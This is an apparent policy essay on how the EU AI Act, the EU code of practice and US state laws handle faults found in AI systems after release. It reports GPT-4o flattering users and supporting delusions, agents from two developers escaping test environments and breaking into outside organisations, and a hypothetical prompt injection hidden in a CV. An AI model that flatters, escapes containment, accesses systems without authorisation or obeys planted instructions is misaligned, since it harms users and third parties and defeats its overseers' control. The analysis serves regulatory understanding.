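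If the insurer has reason to think that normal use of the tool may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the tool. It must also tell the vendor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that checks products on sale) "without undue delay". If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the vendor immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

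The duty to suspend could protect more applicants than any other rule in the Act, because it applies when an employer only suspects a problem. But the Act does not define how strong the suspicion must be. Suppose the tool picks 90 of 300 men and 72 of 300 women in its first six months. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. A cautious employer would stop using the scores, but another could argue that it had no reason to stop yet.

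Article 72 also requires the vendor to run a post-market monitoring system, based on a written plan, that "actively and systematically" collects and analyses data on the tool's performance throughout its life. Where relevant, the vendor must also study how the tool interacts with other AI systems, such as the chatbots that applicants use to write their CVs. This is firmer than NIST's guidance because the vendor cannot just wait for complaints. Like NIST's guidance, the Act sets no sample size or interval. It requires only that monitoring be proportionate to the risk. The vendor also depends on its customers for results, and Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide. A vendor that needs selection rates from every employer should require them in its contracts.

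Once the vendor has reason to consider that the tool breaches the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately bring the tool into compliance, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the employers using the tool. If the fault endangers health, safety or rights, the vendor must investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it and inform the authority. NIST's framework lets the company decide which other parties are "relevant" and should be told. Under Article 20, if one customer finds bias in the tool, other employers using it should hear about it even if they haven't noticed it themselves.

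Article 73 also requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities of each member state where it occurred. The provider must do so as soon as it establishes that the system caused, or probably caused, the incident, and in any case within a fixed time limit. That limit depends on what the incident "directly or indirectly" led to.

| Result | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
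| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |

An infringement is, roughly, "widespread" if it harms people's collective interests in at least two member states other than the one where it began or where the company is based, or if the same operator commits it in at least three member states at once.

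The limits run from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so the vendor's 15 days may have started before the insurer called. The vendor may send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If one company made both the hiring tool and the general-purpose model it runs on, it would usually report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, instead of a national authority.

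After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. But during the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. This could conflict with the duty to correct the fault immediately, since a repair can destroy evidence. The provider can satisfy both duties by keeping a copy of the faulty version and its logs, sending the authorities a short first report and then making the repair. It does not need to wait for their permission.

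Article 9 requires the vendor to run a risk management system for the whole life of the product and to evaluate risks that monitoring reveals. It then requires measures only against risks that were known or foreseeable, so a newly discovered risk that was neither is not covered until the following review, when it counts as known. The vendor must reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", and the vendor is the first to make that judgement.

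Article 9 also requires the vendor to test the tool before release against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. It doesn't expressly require the vendor to repeat those tests after a repair. That requirement is implied, because a vendor can hardly know that a repaired tool complies with the Act without testing it, but the Act would be clearer if it stated the requirement explicitly.

### Repairs that need a new assessment

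Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

If the vendor discovers that the tool penalises career breaks and retrains it without that factor, the retraining is probably a substantial modification, because the vendor had not planned it and it could change the tool's accuracy as well as its treatment of women. The definition makes no exception for repairs that only restore compliance, though one could argue that they should not count.

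A new assessment is a moderate burden for providers of hiring tools. Like providers of almost all other non-biometric Annex III systems, they assess the system themselves, so they have more testing and paperwork to do but don't have to wait for an outside assessor. A manufacturer whose product needs an outside assessor could face a much longer delay. In the meantime, either company can disable the system, which contains the harm without changing how the system works.

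A provider can avoid repeat assessments by describing planned changes in advance. The vendor might state in its original documentation that it will retrain the tool every quarter on recent applicants, within set limits and with set tests. Retraining within those limits would not be a substantial modification. Article 43 provides for this in systems that continue to learn after release, and the same holds for other systems because the general definition of substantial modification covers only unplanned changes. The US Food and Drug Administration approves similar plans for medical devices. Although a vendor cannot specify the repair for an unforeseen bias, it can describe the kinds of repair it might make, such as dropping a factor or reweighting the data.

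Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose, becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. This could happen to the insurer if its staff began using the email assistant to sort job applications. The software firm would then normally have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not use the assistant for high-risk purposes.

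### Attacks, feedback loops and sensitive data

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to remain accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. They must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article names several attacks, including poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. It does not name prompt injection, but its general wording easily covers an instruction hidden in a CV. Providers must take measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". This standard is sensible because no known defence stops every injection, but it also lets a provider argue after a successful attack that its defences were appropriate even though they failed.

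The rule on feedback loops covers only high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A welfare model that adjusts itself after every investigation clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a model qualifies if its provider retrains it once a year on the previous year's investigations, although the same loop can form. Article 10, on training data, partly covers that case because it requires providers to examine their data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

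Checking for bias can require data that EU privacy law protects most strictly, such as ethnicity, religion or health. (Sex is not in that category, so the insurer could compare men and women under the ordinary rules.) Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the data, record their reasons for using it, not share it with anyone else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

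An earlier version of the rule covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also lets providers of other AI systems and deployers use such data, so the insurer could now check its own results by ethnicity. The article states that this wider permission creates no duty to look for bias.

Two of the conditions protect privacy but make bias somewhat harder to detect. The ban on sharing would prevent a vendor from pooling individual records on ethnicity from 20 employers to find a gap sooner. The employers could send totals instead, as Amsterdam did for journalists. The deletion rule is harder to work around. An employer that deletes its data after a repair needs new data to find out whether the repair worked, and may have to justify the collection again.

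### The Commission's draft guidance on incidents

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice dated 26 September, announced draft guidance and a reporting form, and invited comments until 7 November. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version since. The draft is unfinished, with several lists that end in an ellipsis and one sentence that stops at a colon.

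The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* defines a malfunction to include any failure to perform as intended or as described in the provider's technical documentation, such as a misclassification or a significant drop in accuracy. Under the draft, a malfunction causes harm if the harm would not have happened without it, even if the link is indirect. For example, if a system misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly caused the harm. The Commission would exclude incidents that result from wrong and unexpected use by the people operating the system.

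The draft also sets time limits for some vague terms. A deployer that must inform the provider "immediately" has 24 hours to do so. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer should treat it as unreachable and take over its reporting duties.

The Commission reads the Act narrowly on fundamental rights. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires "serious" harm to health, property or the environment, but includes any infringement of fundamental rights. The Commission proposes that providers report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", because authorities could otherwise receive many reports that need no action. But a single employer's biased hiring tool may never infringe rights on a large scale, and the Act mentions scale only to shorten the reporting deadline. Only a court can settle what the Act means, so a provider that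 relied on the Commission's draft would be taking a risk.

### Testing the definition on a leak

If a prompt injection in a stranger's email made the insurer's email assistant send out a confidential price list, nobody would have to report it under Article 73, because an ordinary email assistant is not a high-risk system.

A leak from the screening tool is a closer case. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV that makes the tool include the insurer's salary bands in an automatic reply. The tool is high-risk, but the leak has not hurt anyone or disrupted infrastructure. Confidential business data might count as property, but the draft's tests concern whether the owner can still use the property and what a repair would cost. The insurer still has its salary bands, so the leak is probably not a serious incident.

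If the tool sent out other applicants' files, it could infringe their right to data protection. The Act's wording might then require a report within 15 days. Under the Commission's draft, a leak of ten files would probably be too small to require a report, but a leak of every file might be large enough.

Even if no report is due, a successful injection gives the vendor reason to consider whether the tool still meets Article 15. If it does not, Article 20 requires the vendor to correct it immediately and warn its other customers.

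Other EU laws may also require a report. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting in digital products (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*). They must send a warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). These rules would cover the vendor if its tool counts as a digital product, but a service that runs entirely on the vendor's own servers may not count as one. If the leak includes personal data, the insurer normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. The insurer would also have to report a major incident under the EU's rules on financial firms' computer systems.

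These reports go to different authorities, and a company writes the first one when it knows least. Chatzitheodorou warns in *Four clocks, one incident* that the first filing may become the official record against which regulators judge everything the company later tells them. The company should therefore separate what it has established from what it suspects, particularly in a 24-hour warning.

### Testing the definition on a biased hiring tool

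The screening tool that picks 30% of men and 24% of women is more likely to be reportable. EU law prohibits sex discrimination in hiring, and that prohibition protects a fundamental right. The Commission's draft lists a recruitment system that excludes candidates by gender as an example of a reportable infringement.

But the insurer's tool selects women slightly less often rather than excluding them, and at one employer about 51 women lose an interview over 17 months. Under the draft, the vendor could argue that this is not large-scale. That argument would be much weaker if the same gap existed at 20 employers of that size, where about 1,020 women would lose interviews. The vendor might also defend the gap itself, because EU law permits an employer to use a criterion that disadvantages women if it has a legitimate aim and the criterion is appropriate and necessary. Because "infringement"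 is a legal conclusion, a vendor that doubts one has occurred has an excuse to wait.

Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, the sequence should be as follows:

1. The insurer sees a gap that gives it reason to suspect a risk to applicants' rights. It suspends the tool and tells the vendor and the authority without undue delay.
2. The vendor investigates with the insurer. If it has reason to consider that the tool breaches the Act, it corrects or disables the tool immediately and informs its other customers.
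3. If the insurer concludes that unlawful discrimination has occurred, it tells the vendor immediately (within 24 hours, under the draft) and then the authority.
4. The vendor sends its own report within 15 days of becoming aware, or within two days if the infringement is widespread, as it could be if employers in three member states use the tool.

When bias is modest, the first two steps provide most of the protection, because a vendor may need 17 months of applications to be confident that an infringement has occurred. An authority that judged the system by the number of Article 73 reports would miss most of what Articles 20 and 26 are meant to achieve.

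### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amendment is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is dated 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the amendment in its final vote in June 2026, with 423 members in favour, 57 against and 174 abstaining (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The regulation took effect six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start.

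An amendment to the Act postponed its rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The original Act also required the Commission to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The amendment instead requires the Commission to issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to hiring tools. Providers will still need a plan, but they can organise it differently from the template. This gives small vendors more freedom but makes it harder for authorities to compare vendors' plans.

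Published accounts differ on whether the duties to monitor and to report incidents moved as well. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* labels the reporting duty as in force from 2 August 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, describes the compliance deadlines for Annex III systems as having moved to December 2027. The amended text supports both descriptions, in different senses:

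1. Article 113 starts everything on 2 August 2026 unless it makes an exception. The exception for high-risk systems covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 9, 15, 20 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, and Article 43 is in Section 5 of Chapter III, so all three formally apply already.
2. Those three articles concern only high-risk systems. Article 6, which determines what is high-risk, is in Section 1 and has not started to apply. At present, therefore, no system is legally high-risk.
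3. Article 111 points the same way. If a high-risk system was on the market before the new start date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on.

The duties to monitor and report therefore have no practical effect on any company before the high-risk rules start.

| Rules | Formal start | First practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4a, sensitive data | With the amendment, 27 July 2026 | The same |
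| Articles 43, 72 and 73 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Articles 9, 15, 20 and 26 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The same |

Under Article 111, the Act's high-risk duties may also never apply to the vendor's screening tool if the vendor puts it on the market before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design. (Systems intended for public authorities, such as a city's welfare model, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) If the vendor later discovers a bias that only a redesign would remove, the redesign would bring the tool under the Act, with all the costs of compliance. Article 111 therefore gives the vendor a reason to make the smallest change it can, though discrimination law still gives its customers a reason to insist on the repair.

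### Was the delay justified?

The case for delay is that companies could not tell what compliance would require. Article 15, for example, calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and companies need technical standards to define that word. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that it complies. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, which reproduces Parliament's announcement of the deal, says the delay was meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support were in place first. Without them, a vendor could pay for an assessment in 2026 and have to repeat it when the standards appeared, which would have been hardest for small companies.

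Critics object to the delay for opposite reasons. Raposo considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone the excessive requirements without removing them. Others want the Act enforced as it stands. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

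Waiting harms people whom these systems already assess. If the insurer starts collecting results in December 2027, by about May 2029 it will have enough to detect a six-point gap, rather than by January 2028 under the original date. The authorities will also wait longer for incident reports, which the Commission can use to revise the Act. The Commission can add high-risk uses without a full legislative process if they fall within the areas that Annex III already covers, and it must consider documented harm among other factors.

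The lack of standards is a good reason to delay Article 15 and conformity assessments, but a weak reason to delay the duties that apply after a fault appears. An employer does not need a technical standard to suspend a tool it suspects is discriminatory or to contact the vendor. The Commission had already drafted a reporting form in September 2025. Lawmakers could have applied Article 6 and the duties to suspend, correct and report from August 2026, and postponed the rest. They would have had to define "breach" without the postponed requirements, perhaps by referring to existing discrimination and safety law, but drafting that definition would have been a much smaller task than writing the missing standards. The new dates are also fixed, so the rules will start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers grant another delay.

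### Grok and the ban on sexualised images

The amendment that postponed the high-risk rules also added a ban in response to harm that was already happening. Around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real women so that they appeared undressed or in bikinis. Grok produced large numbers of such pictures, including some of children, and posted many of them publicly.

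Regulators had to rely on laws other than the AI Act. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. X had by then limited the image tool to paying subscribers, and later announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

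The European Commission's *AI Act* lists a ninth prohibited practice, which has been banned since 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system made for this purpose. A provider of a general image tool can also break it if users can readily and repeatedly get such pictures from the tool and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

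Those safeguards must prevent misuse that the provider can foresee and also "correct observed or reported misuse". A provider whose tool was safe at release can therefore fall under the ban later if it ignores reports that users have found a way round its filters. For this one kind of harm, whether a provider may offer a system under the Act depends partly on how it responds after release.

Many of the Grok edits made in January may fall outside the ban, because a picture of a woman in a bikini does not obviously show intimate parts. The ban would also not cover people who requested the edits privately, because the Act does not count someone who uses AI for personal purposes as a deployer. National criminal law has to deal with those users. The AI Office would handle enforcement against a tool like Grok, since xAI makes both the model and the chatbot and X is a very large platform.

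About seven months passed between the first pictures and the amendment's entry into force, and another four before the ban applied. That is fast for EU legislation, but it depended on timing. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus weeks before the pictures appeared, so lawmakers could add the ban to an existing bill, which they had to finish before the high-risk rules started in August. If the pictures had appeared in September 2026, the ban would have needed its own bill.

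## General-purpose models: the EU code, state laws and developers' own frameworks

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. By 29 April it had rolled the update back because the new version flattered users. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the updated model praised almost any idea uncritically and even supported delusions and destructive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

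OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the flattery probably got into the model. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more of what scores well. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

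Before release, OpenAI's standard test sets showed no problem, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small number of them. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the test sets and the A/B test. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discourages it.

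The A/B test was badly suited to detecting this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training. If people rate flattering answers more highly, training on ratings makes a model more flattering, and the model then scores well on a test based on ratings. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted.

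OpenAI finished the release on Friday and monitored use and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it had concluded that there was a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Few faults are as easy to catch as the flattery, which anyone could recognise in a single conversation. The hiring tool's gap between men and women, for example, appears only when results for many applicants are combined. OpenAI also had a working earlier version to return to.

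Afterwards OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over deception, hallucination, or problems with reliability or personality, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is a tester's impression. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. These are sensible responses to what went wrong, but they are promises about OpenAI's internal process, which the company could later change.

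### Monitoring and reassessment under the EU code

In July 2025, the European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could have a significant effect on the EU market. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties for such models. Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are mandatory, so a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way.

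Under Measure 3.5, signatories monitor their models from release until retirement, gathering information about each model's capabilities, tendencies and effects. A company that builds products on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must also monitor the model in those products. The measure lists 11 methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, logs that protect privacy, and watching public forums for patterns of use. Signatories must consider the list but can choose which methods to use. They must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment.

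This monitoring is meant only to find out whether systemic risks are still acceptable. Every signatory must consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others, and the chapter gives risks to public mental health as an example. A model that encourages the delusions of a small fraction of 500 million people could pose such a risk, but the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

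Each signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires it to update the report, and redo the full risk assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. The examples include:

- a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, for instance through further training or new tools
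- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- developments suggesting that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate

A near miss is when a serious incident could have happened but did not. Including similar models is useful because competitors may then have to reassess their own models after one developer's accident. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

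This probably would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because a trigger that depends on what the developer believes will miss changes the developer hasn't measured. Further training had changed the model's tendencies, which is the first example on the list. But OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and had no test for the trait that changed, so before release it had little reason to doubt its safety case.

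If the risks are no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess it before going ahead.

The chapter also requires each signatory to have its own safety framework and to review it at least every 12 months after a model's release. The review must happen sooner if the signatory has reason to think the framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it. Serious incidents and near misses can be such reasons. The review covers whether the framework suits the risks and whether the company has followed it. For each new version, the signatory must log what changed and why, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

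### Reporting a serious incident

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of these models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code sets specific reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The deadlines run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and apply even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model was a cause.

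The first report covers when the incident happened, who suffered what harm, the chain of events, which model was involved and the evidence for its involvement. It also covers what the developer has done or intends to do in response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds a root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. It also describes related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses. The developer must keep its records for at least five years.

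This is more demanding than NIST's guidance, and the four-week updates make it harder for a company to file a short notice and then report nothing more. But the reports go to the authorities, and the incident commitment does not require a developer to warn the software firms that build on its model. The maker of the insurer's email assistant might therefore learn of a serious incident from the news. Article 20 of the Act is better in this respect, because it will require providers of high-risk systems to warn their customers about faults that breach the Act.

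The code is also unclear about cyberattacks. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that make the model work). But its glossary gives precedence to the Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list cybersecurity breaches. A developer could therefore argue that a break-in by its model counts only if it also caused one of the listed harms, such as serious damage to property.

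### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said at a press briefing in September that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or even recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

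The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September.

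By then the office had incidents to ask about. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

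In September it emerged that thousands of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in May (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026)). The agents left about 18,000 messages on the site, a wiki for programmers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but did not say when it arrived or under which rule, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met any deadline.

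Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the takeover met the Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died, infrastructure kept running and there was no obvious serious damage to property. The code makes it easier to report doubtful cases because signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Yet OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", according to a Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv also notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. Reporting therefore depends heavily on what companies are willing to disclose.

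In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story, says the AI Office had asked for more information after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. In November, Uuk described further questions from the Commission about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response.

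Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and an agent that escapes from a test may be running on a model that isn't yet on sale. But the code's signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The case for applying the Act is stronger if the model was a version of one already on sale in the EU. The exemption may well mean that developers have to report a break-in by a released model but not the same break-in by a more powerful one still in testing, which would be odd.

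The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone or restricted a model so far. Four months is too short to call that a failure, because the office needs the facts before it can order anything. The office's capacity is a more lasting concern. The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

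### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which means roughly a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage
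- loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury
- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, that results in death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments in 2026 brought its wording close to that of California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main difference is that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days.

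| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary; the duty behind it has been enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Threshold | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights; serious disruption of infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or compromised weights; certain deception by a model | Close to California's |
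| First report | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for an imminent risk, an appropriate authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
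| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Few events will trigger New York's deadline, although it looks the strictest. If a model broke into another company's servers, injured nobody and did $5 million of damage, the developer would have five days to report it under the EU code, provided the code's wording on cyberattacks prevails over the Act's definition. In California and New York, the developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes. If the break-in began during a test, the developer might also argue that the test was designed to provoke such behaviour.

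The state laws have one advantage over the EU's rules. California's law covers models that a developer uses only internally, so a company cannot avoid reporting just because it has not put the model on the market.

None of the three would clearly have required a report on GPT-4o's flattery. If a flattering answer had contributed to a user's death, the EU code would have given OpenAI ten days to report it after learning that its model was involved. The state laws probably still would not have applied, because a chatbot giving one person terrible advice is neither a loss of control nor a catastrophe on the scale they define.

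### How good are the developers' own frameworks?

California and the EU both rely heavily on frameworks that developers write themselves. California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and follow it, and the state can fine them if they don't. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the non-profit SaferAI examined what 12 of these frameworks promised. They used 65 weighted criteria based on standards from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

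Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A hypothetical company that combined the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was largest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined score was 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, which is hard to excuse because companies in other industries already have them and appointing one doesn't depend on new science.

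Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, so a careful company with a thin document would score lower than a careless one with a thorough document. They also checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. A median of 18% means that the documents contain little of what a nuclear regulator would expect, not that the companies do only 18% of what they should.

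Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, which is the most important result for risks discovered after release. Their frameworks concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. In each category, a company is supposed to build a risk model, which traces the steps by which its AI could lead to harm and helps the company decide where to put safeguards. The company should correct that model after release if it finds a step nobody had thought of or a safeguard that fails in practice. Without a process for noticing new kinds of risk, it has little information for making such corrections. OpenAI did learn from GPT-4o, but it applied the lessons it described to its release checks, and it admitted that its review of general behaviour was less formal than its handling of the risks it already tracked.

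The frameworks also leave companies a lot of freedom in how they respond once they have found a risk. Stelling and colleagues found many phrases such as "may consider" in commitments to major steps like pausing development. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

By late 2026 the rules on developers' frameworks were stricter. Companies that have signed the EU code must review their frameworks after relevant incidents and near misses, and record what they changed and why. California requires large developers to review theirs every year and to publish their reasons within 30 days of a material change. These rules address much of the complaint about unexplained weakening, but a company can still weaken a commitment if it explains why.

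The frameworks have changed too, so the 2025 scores no longer describe all of them. Anthropic, which had the highest score, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company now promises to publish risk reports every three to six months, which gives it a regular occasion to explain what it has learned since a model's release. It also dropped an earlier promise to pause development unilaterally if safeguards were not ready. The new reports could justify raising Anthropic's score, while the dropped promise could justify lowering it.

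The year's incidents fit the evaluation's criticisms fairly well. Stelling and colleagues had called the frameworks' safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", with companies mostly describing research they hoped to do. Within a year, agents from two leading developers had broken into outside organisations. This doesn't prove that better frameworks would have prevented the break-ins. But in November the Commission was still asking how the companies had changed their risk assessments, so it evidently did not assume that they had.

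### Why published weights cannot be recalled

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update in about a day because people used the model through OpenAI's servers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Whoever has a copy can run the model on their own computers without contacting the developer. The developer has no way to switch off or replace that copy, or to find out that it exists.

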